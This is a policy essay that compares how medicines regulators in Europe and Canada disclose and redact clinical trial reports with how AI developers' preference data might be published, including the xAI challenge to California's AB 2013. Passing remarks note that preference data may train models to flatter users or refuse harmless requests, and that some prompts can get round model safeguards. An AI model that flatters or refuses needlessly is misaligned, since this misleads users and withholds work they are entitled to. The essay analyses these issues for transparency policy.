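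Drug companies had feared that a rival could copy a study report into its own application for approval. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk point out that another rule in Europe already prevents other companies, for a fixed period, from relying on the original company's data to get a medicine approved, even if the data are public. The fear is more realistic in countries with weaker rules. The agency's terms of use forbid commercial exploitation, but they bind only the person who first downloads a report, and the agency has historically declined to identify its users. It watermarks the pages to make misuse easier to spot.

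In a survey eight months after the agency's website opened, some people connected with the drug industry said they used it to follow competitors' activities and to compare their own reports with others'. Under the European test, a company must show a specific harm before the agency will withhold a passage, even though the company may lose some advantage when competitors learn from its work.

### Canada's rule and its exceptions

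Peter Doshi, who with Tom Jefferson had requested the Tamiflu reports from the European agency in 2011, also asked Health Canada for unpublished trial reports on three human papillomavirus vaccines and two flu drugs. A 2014 Canadian statute lets the health minister disclose confidential business information to people who work to protect or promote public health. Health Canada would release the reports only if Doshi signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused and took the Canadian government to court.

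In *Doshi v Canada* (2018), the Federal Court found Health Canada's refusal unreasonable. Officials had applied a general policy of secrecy without properly weighing the statute's purpose of making medicines safer through more openness, or Doshi's freedom of expression. That freedom matters because a researcher who may read evidence but not discuss it can do little to correct the public record. The judge ordered Health Canada to give Doshi the reports.

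Canada's 2019 regulation went further, but two kinds of clinical information can stay secret even after Health Canada's final decision on a product. One is information the company did not use to support its proposed conditions of use. The other is a description of tests, methods or assays that only that company uses.

Critics object mainly to the exception for unused information. Suppose a company measures a drug's effects on both pain and sleep, then seeks approval for the drug only as a painkiller. The sleep results might remain secret, even though doctors can prescribe the drug for sleep. The results a company chose not to rely on may also be the disappointing ones.

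A similar exception for preference data would do more damage, because it would cover every judgment a developer discards before the final training run, including the work of annotators the developer dismisses.

### An American test that depends on habit

US freedom of information law gives companies an easier way to keep documents secret. Until 2019, courts generally asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court rejected that requirement. Commercial information that a company customarily and actually keeps private can now count as confidential, at least when the government has promised to keep it private.

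Most leading developers would easily meet this test because they already keep preference data private. A regulator that collected the data under such a rule might be unable to release any of it, even records whose publication would harm nobody. A disclosure law that exempted "confidential information" could therefore have opposite effects in the EU and the US. To avoid this, a US law would have to define the exemption in terms of harm.

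### What preference data cost and what rivals would gain

Preference data are expensive. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000 and estimates that developers probably spend millions on data that never reach a final model. Developers also need staff to write instructions, check weekly deliveries and revise the task. Vendors have a limited supply of skilled annotators and favour large or prestigious customers, so a new company may struggle to buy similar data quickly even if it has the money.

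Cost alone does not make something a trade secret. NVIDIA paid for human judgments and then gave them away. Under the European test, a developer would have to explain how publication would help its rivals, and that explanation would depend on the kind of data.

Preference records work best for the model they came from. Lambert explains that developers want annotators to compare responses from the model family they are training, because each family has its own writing patterns. A rival that obtained the records would get judgments on mistakes its own model may not make. The records also become less useful as models improve and stop making the old mistakes.

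They still have some value to others, since Meta used public data from Anthropic and OpenAI for Llama 2. The prompts may be worth more than the judgments. They determine which topics a model is trained on, and a rival could run them through its own model and have an AI judge compare the responses. A developer that wanted to publish evidence about its model's values while protecting its investment might reasonably withhold some specialist prompts on mathematics or programming, but it would have less reason to withhold prompts about religion or abortion.

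Many vendor contracts ban publication of the data, but a promise between two companies does not by itself prove that publication would harm either of them. The vendor may have a real interest in secrecy, since it can sell similar data to other customers only if they cannot get it free. But a disclosure law could apply only to contracts signed after a certain date, which would give vendors time to change their terms and prices.

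### Distillation

Rivals can also extract judgments from a finished model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, some requests had Claude grade answers against set criteria, as a reward model does.

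Developers can cite this dispute as evidence that rivals want their models' judgments enough to break the terms of service. A company willing to do that would certainly download a published dataset, so the risk of copying is more than hypothetical.

Distillation weakens the case for secrecy, because a rival that can have Claude judge answers in bulk, as UltraFeedback did with GPT-4, has less need of Anthropic's original records. Publishing ordinary comparisons, such as which of two emails is more polite, would therefore reveal little that a rival could not already get. Secrecy probably protects more in fields where models are still unreliable judges and the developer has had to pay experts to judge answers instead.

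### xAI against California

The first major court test of these claims concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. That is much less disclosure than publishing preference records. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and the next day posted a brief summary that it believed revealed no secrets. It wants the court to stop the state from demanding more.

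*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods of cleaning and refining them, are trade secrets. Under both California and federal law, a trade secret must be valuable because others do not know it, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. xAI argues that rivals would immediately try to acquire any source they learned they lacked, that the size of its datasets would help them find gaps in their own, and that its cleaning methods would show them which data xAI considers most useful.

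To show that it guards this information, xAI lists confidentiality agreements with all employees, secure storage, and access limited by role and time. Measures like these would satisfy the secrecy half of the definition for most large developers. It is harder to show that a particular fact is valuable because rivals do not know it.

xAI then argues that forced publication would take its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. It relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about data that pesticide makers had submitted to the government. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. It found that disclosure could be a taking where companies had handed over data under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not where they had submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

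A law's timing can affect whether it survives a legal challenge. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that California's law covers models released since 2022, although the state enacted it only in 2024. This could strengthen xAI's claim, because the company may reasonably have expected secrecy when it assembled its early datasets. A law limited to preference data collected after its passage would be easier to defend.

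On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found the company's trade-secret claim too general. xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, but had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, so xAI may do better with more specific evidence.

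PTC had lost in Europe for a similar reason, though under different law. Each company defended a whole category of information without showing which part would cause harm if disclosed. xAI's position is also awkward because, as Sokhansanj points out, OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. If California accepts those, xAI would probably have to explain why a similar summary of its own data would reveal more.

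xAI came closer to winning on free speech. It argued that the state was forcing it to speak, and that consumers care how a model performs, not how its maker trained it. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He treated them as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than other speech, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually succeed. He did not yet have enough evidence to decide whether the law demands more than it needs to.

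xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. xAI argued in its written reply that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the suit continues, and the company must comply for now.

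In a separate case, Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial in July 2026 because of an error in the jury instructions. The judge had told jurors that XP Power, the company accused of stealing secrets, had to prove that others could have lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered them. The case was a dispute between two companies, not a challenge to a disclosure law, but it is some evidence that the court expects those who claim a secret to prove it.

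Lawmakers can also avoid part of this dispute by writing an exception into the statute. California's SB 53, which requires safety reports from large developers, lets them redact trade secrets. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Sokhansanj sees such exceptions as a safety valve that may also weaken transparency. The European agency reviews redactions before it publishes a report, whereas developers in California decide first what to redact, and an excessive redaction may remain unless the state investigates.

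### Evidence about a product or a recipe for making it

A clinical trial report is evidence about a medicine that already exists, while preference data help to make a model. Developers can argue that this difference makes the comparison invalid, and medicine's own rules give that argument some support.

In an application to sell a medicine in the EU, the clinical module contains the trial reports, and the quality module explains how the company makes the medicine, including its composition, manufacturing steps and purity checks. Policy 0070 covers clinical documents and leaves the quality module unpublished. If preference data are part of a manufacturing process, a consistent regulator would keep them secret too and publish the results of tests on the finished model, which developers often release already.

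Much of this objection is correct. A competitor that reads a trial report still has to develop its own drug, but one that obtains preference records can put them straight into training. AI also has no equivalent of the rule that stops drug companies from relying on each other's data. That rule works because a drug company must submit evidence to a regulator, who can see where the evidence came from. An AI developer could train on a rival's records in private, and this would be hard to prove from the finished model.

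However, preference data also record what the developer chose to reward. In medicine, the trial protocol, not the manufacturing file, defines success by naming the main outcome, such as survival or fewer heart attacks, and regulators publish the protocol. Preference data combine the functions of both documents, because they are material for training and also show which answers the developer treated as better. If the chosen responses regularly flatter the user and the rejected ones correct a mistake, the data are evidence that the training rewarded flattery, even if the developer never intended it.

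The objection is also incomplete, because the European Medicines Agency examines the quality module before recommending approval, and inspectors can visit the factory. Treating preference data like a manufacturing file would therefore mean giving the data to a regulator in confidence, which developers in Europe and the United States do not routinely do now.

In the EU, the leaflet in a packet of medicine lists the active substance and the other ingredients but does not explain how the medicine is made. By analogy, a developer might publish its annotator guidelines, the sources of its preference judgments and the proportion made by AI, while keeping the complete records secret.

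American courts may be less willing to accept even an ingredient list. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then make them public. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down the requirement as a taking of trade secrets. xAI cites that ruling in its own case. The ruling does not bind the Ninth Circuit, but it suggests that an American law on preference data might fail where a similar European one would survive.

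### Three items under the European test

The PTC test offers a way to avoid classifying preference data as either evidence or recipe. The judges required the company to explain what harm would follow from releasing particular information, regardless of the document's category. The answer can differ for guidelines, a sample of records and a complete dataset.

Applying the test to AI is largely hypothetical, because it comes from a law on documents that EU bodies hold, and they hold few about preference data. If the EU's AI Office obtained such documents, the AI Act would require it to protect trade secrets. EU courts also allow general presumptions of secrecy for some investigation files, such as those on mergers, and the office might ask for the same presumption for its own files. The table shows the likely results if the ordinary test applied.

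| Item | What a rival could do with it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator guidelines | Copy particular instructions | Release, with a few passages withheld |
| Random sample of 1,000 records | Estimate which subjects the developer concentrates on | Release, with some records withheld |
| Full dataset | Train its own models on the records | Withhold while the data are still useful to rivals |

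A developer would struggle to justify keeping all of its guidelines secret. It might succeed with a passage on how experts should grade a difficult type of computer program, if it could explain why rivals had not worked out the same method. Instructions on political questions, flattery or refusals would be harder to defend, since they reveal the developer's values more than its technical skill. NVIDIA published its guidelines, and OpenAI published those for InstructGPT, which makes a claim that disclosure inevitably causes harm less convincing. Some instructions on dangerous requests might help people get around a model's safeguards. That is a public safety reason to withhold them, and it would need a separate exception.

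A random sample would inform the public without helping rivals much. If 100 of 1,000 records concerned politics, an outsider could estimate with 95% confidence that politics made up about 8% to 12% of the full dataset. Rivals would learn this too, and a developer might show that the mix of technical subjects reveals its plans for a new product. But 1,000 records would add little to a rival's training. Christian and colleagues needed about 100 times as many to overcome most of what their reward models had inherited from the starting models. The developer would probably have to object to individual records, such as those containing a customer's unpublished code, and release the rest.

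The full dataset is different because the harm from publishing it is easy to describe and has a precedent in Meta's use of other companies' data. A developer could explain which records a rival would want, what they had cost and how the rival would train on them. For a recent dataset with many expert judgments, this explanation would probably meet the test. People who wanted the dataset published would then have to show an overriding public interest and explain why the guidelines, a sample or confidential access for auditors would not be enough.

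The developer's claim would weaken with time. Few companies would gain much in 2026 from comparisons between the answers of 2022 models, but researchers could still use the comparisons to study what those models had learned to treat as good. Lawmakers could follow Canada's example and end confidentiality at a fixed point, such as two years after the developer withdraws the model, unless the developer can show that a particular part of the data still gives it an advantage.

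## How documents are redacted and people made anonymous

European and Canadian medicines regulators let the drug company propose which words to black out, within the legal limits on what it may withhold, and then check its proposals. In Europe, far more information has been withheld to protect patients' privacy, where the company has more freedom to decide, than to protect commercial secrets. Privacy would be harder still to protect in preference data, because much of it is free text in which people may write anything about themselves.

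### The European procedure

The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025) explains that before the agency's scientific committee gives its opinion on a medicine, staff send the company a list of the documents they expect to publish. The company has 14 days to agree or object. It then highlights the passages it wants to withhold in a copy of each document. For a new medicine, this redaction proposal is due no later than 30 days after the committee's opinion.

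The review that follows takes up to 84 days, according to *Transparency*, a presentation to drug companies (Quigley, 2023). The table lists the main steps from an older version of the European Medicines Agency's guidance, which gives the same total.

| Day of the review | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agency receives the redaction proposal, the justification tables and a report on how the company made patients anonymous |
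| 10 | Staff finish checking that the package is complete |
| 47 | The agency accepts or rejects each claim of commercial secrecy and comments on the anonymisation |
| 54 | The company agrees in writing to the decisions on secrecy |
| 61 | The company answers the comments on anonymisation |
| 74 | The company submits the final version |
| 84 | The agency publishes it |

A company that submits on the last permitted day and uses the whole 84 days finishes 114 days after the opinion. The agency's deadline for publication is 120 days after the opinion, which leaves only six days for any delay.

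The justification table is the main check on commercial secrecy. A company must complete one for every document in which it claims a secret, and explain how publishing each passage would harm the company. Agency staff ask for clarification if the company gives the same vague reason in every row. There is only one round of questions, and the company has five to seven days to answer. If it does not, the agency rejects the redaction.

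A company that still disagrees can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to keep the disputed passages secret in the meantime. While the court considers the request for secrecy, the agency publishes a version with the company's redactions, which it replaces after the court rules on that request.

The agency has less power over anonymisation. It checks whether the company followed the guidance and applied its method consistently, and the company has to respond to the agency's comments. But the agency does not formally endorse the method, and the company remains responsible for making sure nobody can identify the patients.

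According to EMA, a black box with a red label covers commercial information in the published documents, and a light blue box covers personal data. Readers can therefore see where something is missing and which of the two reasons applies. They can also read the company's report on how it made personal data anonymous. However, the agency does not publish its assessment of commercial redactions, so readers cannot find out why it accepted a particular one.

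### The Canadian procedure

Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019) describes a similar process that starts later. Health Canada normally contacts the company on the day it decides on the product, and the company has 60 days to propose redactions. Health Canada aims to publish within 120 days of the start of the process.

Companies fill in a "control sheet" instead of a justification table. Each row contains the page number, the exact text, the legal exception the company relies on and the company's detailed reason, followed by the regulator's decision and reason. In Health Canada's sample row, a company wants to hide its modification of a laboratory test, and the regulator refuses because the information is already public. After a refusal, the company has one more chance to justify the redaction.

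Health Canada makes the final decision on everything it releases, including anonymisation. It rejects any change to the data that the company has not adequately justified, which gives it more control over privacy redactions than the European agency has.

A company can reuse the version that the European agency accepted if it certifies that the original information was identical. The two regulators are also testing a shared procedure, in which one reviews the documents and both publish them. AI developers that faced disclosure laws in several countries would have good reason to ask for the same arrangement.

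### How many redactions the agency rejects

The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) has the most detailed figures. In the policy's first year, companies proposed 454 redactions for commercial secrecy, counting each item once per document. The agency rejected 345 (76%) and accepted the other 109, which affected 134 of about 1.3 million published pages. Health Canada's guidance gives no comparable rate.

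Many of the rejected claims were careless. Staff cited insufficient justification 216 times and found that the information was already public 172 times. They also cited the public's interest in the information 57 times. A single rejection could have more than one reason.

The accepted claims were mostly about how to make or test a product. The largest group, 39 redactions, covered the exact composition of a medicine. Another 24 covered laboratory methods, and 18 covered plans for future development. Most of the redacted information would help a competitor more than it would help a doctor or patient. This suggests that the review can separate commercial details from evidence fairly well, even when both appear in one document.

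Companies proposed commercial redactions in 28 of 54 applications in the first year, but Quigley counted such proposals in only seven of the 46 COVID-19 applications that the agency published in 2022. The agency accepted some redactions in three of those seven. Companies had probably learned which redactions the agency would reject, although they may also have had less to hide about medicines under so much public scrutiny.

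These figures do not show how much companies would redact if nobody checked. A company that expects the agency to reject some redactions may request more than it needs. Without a reviewer, it might redact less to avoid looking secretive, or it might keep all 454 redactions.

### What privacy redactions cost the reader

Clinical study reports contain case narratives, short accounts of what happened to individual patients, usually those who died or suffered serious side effects. A narrative might describe a woman whose liver failed twelve days after her first dose, and mention that she was also taking another drug known to damage the liver. The summary table would record only that a patient had liver failure, but a reader needs the other details to judge whether the trial drug caused it.

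In the first year, 38 of the 54 applications contained case narratives, and companies blacked out the narratives completely in 27 of those 38. In 11 applications, they also removed patients' side effects throughout the study reports. Readers lost much more medical evidence this way than through the 134 pages withheld for commercial secrecy. The European Medicines Agency acknowledges that blacking out whole narratives makes the reports less useful.

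The agency now tells companies not to black out whole patient narratives routinely. They should change or hide the details that could identify the patient, and leave the side effects and routine medical procedures readable. A company that still wants to black out everything must explain why in its anonymisation report.

It is less clear how much redaction hinders research. In one review, authors who had used clinical study reports raised no specific concerns about redacted ones. This is mildly reassuring, but people who have seen only the redacted version may not know what they missed. In the agency's 2017 survey, 75 of the 100 people who had used the published data found them useful and 8 did not. The main complaints included anonymisation, the lack of individual patient listings and the awkward arrangement of the files.

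In 19 of the first 54 applications, the company's final version was not fit to publish when it first arrived, and staff sent it back. Most often, the company had left out privacy redactions or applied them incorrectly. One error still reached publication in 2017, when a company failed to lock its redactions and readers could see the text underneath. A member of the public reported it the next day, and the agency removed the documents within hours. It judged the risk to patients negligible, no doubt partly because the medicine was a generic. An AI developer that made the same mistake with a popular dataset could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

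### Anonymisation in numbers

Direct identifiers, such as names, email addresses and telephone numbers, are easy to remove because they point to one person and have little scientific value. Indirect identifiers, such as age, sex, country and dates, are harder to deal with. Each applies to many people, but a combination may apply to only one, and researchers often need them to understand the results.

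The standard measure of risk is simple. If a number of people in the data share the same indirect identifiers, the chance of picking the right one is

risk of re-identification = 1 / number of people in the group

A patient with a unique combination of traits has a risk of 1 of being re-identified, and a patient in a group of five with the same combination has a risk of 0.2. The European Medicines Agency advises a limit of 0.09 for documents that anyone can read, which corresponds to a group of 11 (1/11 is about 0.09). Health Canada encourages the same limit. For public release, the European agency recommends using the highest risk in the data, so a single patient in a group of three would put the data over the limit even if everyone else were in a group of 100.

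The limit is a recommendation, and a company may choose another if it explains why. It may also choose which group to use when calculating the risk that someone could be identified. Health Canada accepts people in the trial, people in similar trials, or everyone in a region with the same characteristics. The wider the group, the lower the calculated risk and the less the company has to change in the documents. A wide group makes sense if outsiders do not know who took part, but it understates the risk if a neighbour or colleague knows that a particular person did.

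A company that exceeds the limit can delete details or make them less exact. It can shorten a patient's date of birth from 19 August 1978 to 1978, or replace an age of 56 with "50 to 60" or a country with a continent. It can also move all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days. If a patient took a drug on 3 March and had a seizure on 10 March, the published dates might be 21 and 28 February. This hides the real dates but still shows that the seizure came a week after the drug.

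Both regulators prefer these methods to deletion because the methods keep more of the evidence. In the first year, however, companies relied mainly on redaction in 41 applications and on changing the data in only two. Most had already written their reports, and blacking out parts of a finished report is easier than rewriting it.

Many companies rate the risk as high, medium or low instead of calculating it, using facts such as how common the disease is and how many people were in the trial. The agency calls this a qualitative assessment. EMA counted 40 applications with qualitative assessments in 2025, 31 with quantitative ones and 17 that mixed the two. Another four contained no personal data and needed no assessment. Companies therefore used numbers in 48 of the 88 applications that were assessed, or 55%, compared with four of 43 in the first year. Health Canada argues that measuring the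 risk is more precise and usually preserves more information, because a company that has not measured it may delete too much to be safe.

The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) makes risk assessment the preferred approach and requires every company to describe its method on a standard form, so the methods are easier to compare.

### A worked preference record

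The same calculation works for annotators. In an invented dataset, a user asks whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. An annotator compares a response that sets out both sides with one that argues against allowing it, and picks the second. The record describes this annotator as a nurse in Portugal, aged 30 to 34, and three other annotators in the dataset have the same description.

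The risk is 1/4, or 0.25, nearly three times the limit. The developer has to make one or more details less exact until the group contains 11 people. The table shows some options, using invented numbers.

| Published description | Annotators who fit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 30–34, nurse | 4 | 0.25 |
| Portugal, 30–34, health worker | 7 | 0.14 |
| Portugal, 30–39, health worker | 12 | 0.08 |
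| Southern Europe, 30–34, nurse | 11 | 0.09 |
| Portugal, 30–34, no occupation | 19 | 0.05 |

Changing "nurse" to "health worker" alone is not enough. Any of the last three options would meet the limit, and the best one depends on what readers want to study. The third row is better for comparing countries, and the fourth for comparing occupations. Deleting the occupation gives the lowest risk, but then nobody could check whether nurses judge medical answers differently from other people.

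The developer should publish only one version. If it published both the third and the fourth, a reader could match the records and recover the original description.

The risk calculation must also count annotators rather than records. If each of the four nurses judged 500 pairs, 2,000 records would carry the same description. Counting records would put the risk at 0.0005, but because only four people made those judgments, the risk would be 0.25.

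A group of 11 may not protect people's opinions. If the developer chooses the third row and all 12 health workers picked the answer against assisted dying, anyone who knows that a Portuguese colleague in her thirties worked on the dataset can tell what she chose without finding her record. One remedy, l-diversity, requires every group to contain several different answers. The European Medicines Agency is reluctant to recommend it for clinical reports because it limits the conclusions researchers can draw. It is more attractive for preference data on religion, abortion or assisted dying, because the published judgment may itself be sensitive.

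A developer could avoid the problem by removing all annotator details from such records, but these are the records where readers most need to know whose views the data represent. It could instead remove the details from individual records and publish them as totals, such as the share of health workers who preferred each answer. This would answer many questions about representation, but readers could no longer test whether age or country explained a difference between groups.

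Researchers need a code for each annotator so they can tell whether a pattern comes from hundreds of people or a few busy ones, and whether a person answers the same question consistently. But a long series of judgments linked by one code may reveal the annotator's politics, religion and health. Drug companies sometimes give patients one code in a trial and another in its follow-up study, which protects their privacy but prevents researchers from linking the two sets of records. A developer might similarly give annotators a separate code for sensitive subjects. Researchers could then study consistency within those subjects without linking the answers to the annotator's other judgments.

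### Comments and private conversations

Annotators' written reasons can identify them even after the other fields have been carefully redacted. If the nurse in the example explained her choice with "I see this every week on the cancer ward in Évora", she would narrow the group from 12 health workers to perhaps one. The rule for case narratives suggests hiding the ward and the town but keeping the rest, so readers still learn that she relied on experience at work. Software can find many names and places, but a person would have to check a sample, because an unusual anecdote can identify someone even if it includes no names or places.

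Writing style is harder to hide. The European agency tells companies to remove all handwriting from clinical reports, because handwriting counts as personal data regardless of its content. A typed comment in a distinctive style might also identify its writer to someone who knows their other writing. If this risk were serious, a developer could publish a short summary of each reason instead, although readers would then depend on the summary's accuracy.

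Users' conversations with a chatbot are the hardest material to anonymize. A person who asks for advice about a divorce may mention an employer, an illness, a child's school and the other parent's debts. Hardly any two conversations are alike, so almost every user would be in a group of one. Making the details vague enough to form groups of 11 could leave little worth reading. Even if the user has agreed to publication, the other parent may not have.

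Health Canada decided not to publish individual patient records with other clinical documents because the records contain so much personal information, some of it in free text, that anonymising them would take considerable resources and destroy much of their research value. The same reasoning supports keeping real conversations out of a public dataset. Developers could publish counts by subject and prompts that annotators wrote for the purpose, and give only approved researchers access to the real conversations, in a secure system.

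### Hazardous content

Preference data can contain dangerous information that clinical reports rarely do. To teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer needs examples of such requests, and the rejected response may be one that answers the request well. For example, if the request is for help making a nerve agent, the chosen response could be a harmless refusal and the rejected one usable instructions. Such a record, like guidelines on dangerous requests, would need a separate exception to disclosure for public safety.

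Leaving out every record in which a response refuses would be the easiest solution, but it would remove the best evidence of where the developer draws the line. Some of these records involve harmless requests, such as a question about the safe dose of a common painkiller, a violent scene in a novel or a request to criticise a government. If annotators regularly preferred a refusal in such cases, the model may have learned to be needlessly cautious, including about politics. Annotators may also have accepted answers that most people would consider dangerous, which could make the model too permissive.

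Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, of which 800 include a refusal, and 60 of those 800 also contain dangerous instructions. If the developer withholds all 800, a reader who counts refusals will find none and may wrongly conclude that the developer never rewarded them. If it blacks out only the dangerous passages in the 60, the reader can examine the other 740 in full. Even for the 60, the developer could publish the general subject, which response refused, which one the annotators preferred and how strongly. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 already has a gap like the one left by withholding all 800, because annotators had to skip unsafe requests.

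Instructions for making a weapon would stay redacted indefinitely, but a prompt that tricks the current model into ignoring its safeguards is dangerous only until the developer fixes the weakness. The European agency lets a company temporarily hide interim results from an unfinished trial if the people running it do not yet know who received the drug, because publishing the results could spoil the rest of the trial. A similar rule could require the developer to name a date or event, such as the withdrawal of the affected model, after which it will publish the prompt.

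A developer could also misuse the label "hazardous" to hide embarrassing judgments about extremism or drugs by claiming that they endanger the public. A reviewer would need to see the original text and know enough about chemistry, biology or computer security to judge that claim. A specialist in privacy or competition may not have that knowledge.

The European procedure would have to change to handle a dataset of this size. If 1% of the 233,319 records that Zhang and colleagues collected needed a redaction, the reviewer would face about 2,300 passages, five times as many as the European agency assessed for commercial secrecy in its first year. A developer could justify each type of redaction once, label every passage with its type, and let the reviewer inspect a random sample. If 30 of 300 sampled redactions were unjustified, the share in the whole set would probably be between about 7% and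 13%, and the reviewer could send the set back.

### Redaction clauses in California and New York

American AI laws rely much more on the developer's own judgment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover safety documents, not preference data, but lawmakers who wanted to extend disclosure would probably start from the wording of these laws. The table compares SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before it agreed on changes with the governor.

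| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as first passed | European Medicines Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy of employees or customers, information that other laws protect or control | Commercial confidentiality, personal data and, temporarily, results of blinded trials |
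| Duty to justify | In the published document, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No explicit duty | To the agency, passage by passage for commercial secrets |
| Keeping the original | Five years | As long as the model is in use, plus five years | The agency already has it |
| Review | None before publication | State officials could demand a copy with almost nothing redacted | Before publication |

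The later changes brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's SB 53, so California's approach to redaction should largely apply in both states. Developers can redact on similar grounds, but they must publish an explanation and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York probably gave up its easy access to the fuller copy as part of that deal.

SB 53 is better than the European procedure in one respect, because the public can read the reason for a redaction. But the European agency rejected three quarters of the claims of commercial confidentiality it examined and sent back a third of the final packages, which it could do only because it saw the unredacted documents.

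The grounds for redaction would also need rewriting for preference data. "Public safety" in SB 53 is broad enough to let a developer withhold every refusal example. The first version of the RAISE Act protected the privacy of employees and customers, but not that of contract annotators who work for a vendor. SB 53 has no separate ground for privacy and would protect annotators only where some other law already does. A developer might therefore have to publish details that could identify annotators, or stretch a claim of trade secrecy to withhold those details.

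## Access for approved researchers and auditors

Redaction makes a document safe for anyone to read, but it may remove details that researchers need. Under controlled access, a researcher applies to see the fuller data, signs a contract and often has to work inside a secure computer system. Most sharing of individual participant data in medicine works this way. AI developers have recently begun using a narrower version, in which a few outside auditors work inside the company.

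Platforms vary in how tightly they control access to data. According to *Sharing individual participant data*, a review for researchers who combine the results of many trials, some databases let anyone download fully anonymised records. At the other extreme, the DataSHIELD system runs a researcher's calculations on the data and returns only the results. Most platforms fall in between.

Publication and controlled access can also work together. Edmonds and colleagues suggested that Canada publish trial protocols and clinical study reports, and give patient-level data only to eligible people who promise to protect personal information. An AI developer could similarly publish its annotator guidelines and let approved researchers see the preference records.

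### How a request works

Three platforms handle many of the requests for drug companies' data. According to *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use*, Johnson & Johnson funds the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, and a group of companies and research funders pays for ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR). The third platform belongs to Vivli, an independent non-profit organisation that launched it in 2018.

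Geifman, Bollyky and colleagues (2015), in *Opening clinical trial data*, describe what CSDR required of them. A researcher picks trials from a list and writes a proposal with a summary for laypeople, the study design, the outcomes of interest, a statistical analysis plan and a publication plan. If an independent panel approves the proposal, the researcher and the companies sign a data-sharing agreement. The companies then anonymise the data and put them on the platform, where the researcher can analyse but not remove them. CSDR also asks whether an ethics committee has approved the project, although So and Knoppers (2017), in *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data*, report that it usually does not ask for proof.

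YODA's terms are similar. Applicants need a defined analysis plan and may not use the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes, according to a Johnson & Johnson company's summary in *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, a cancer trial report.

The process can be slow. Geifman and colleagues sent CSDR four proposals in the winter of 2014–15 and waited more than two months for each decision. Five months after applying, they still had no data. One proposal had failed, two still needed a signed agreement, and the data for the fourth had not arrived. Four requests to a young platform are weak evidence of how it works today, but in a later study the median wait for data was 253 days.

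The same team got cancer data within days from Project Data Sphere, a platform with a much simpler application. But the platform offered only the records of patients in the comparison groups, so nobody could use them to check whether a drug had worked. Some files came without an explanation of what the columns meant.

A secure workspace would suit preference data well because a researcher could count how often annotators chose the more flattering answer, but a rival posing as a researcher could not easily copy the records. The platform would also have to check what people take out, because a reward model trained in the workspace would retain much of the data's commercial value.

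The analysis plan is harder to adapt. It discourages people from running a hundred comparisons and reporting only the five that look alarming. But someone who suspects a dataset has a fault, without knowing which, needs to explore the data before writing a plan. A platform could let users explore a small sample, then ask for a plan before giving them access to the rest.

### Who can refuse

At both CSDR and Vivli, companies can refuse requests for data they produced, according to a group of British trial specialists who responded to the UK medicines regulator's "Consultation on proposals for legislative changes for clinical trials". Johnson & Johnson has YODA evaluate requests for its trial data, which makes it harder for the company to refuse a critic.

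Outright rejection is uncommon. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, reports that in the platforms' first years, review panels rejected only 6.8% of the proposals that reached them. But researchers can fail to get data in other ways. Ohmann, Moher and colleagues, in *Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials*, collected figures on what happened to the 473 proposals that CSDR received from 2014 to January 2019:

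| Stage | Proposals remaining |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 473 |
| Passed the first checks, including whether the data were available | 364 |
| Approved by the panel | 291 |
| Researchers got access to the data | 222 |

The panel approved 80% of the proposals it reviewed, but fewer than half of all applicants got data. Among the 69 approved projects without data, some researchers may still have been negotiating their agreements, and others may have given up.

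Companies can also leave a trial off the list. Ohmann and colleagues cite a check of 966 trials that large users of CSDR had completed at least 18 months earlier. The companies had listed 53% of them, and only 40% came with every dataset and document. Researchers do not apply for data from trials they cannot find, so the rejection rate does not count these omissions.

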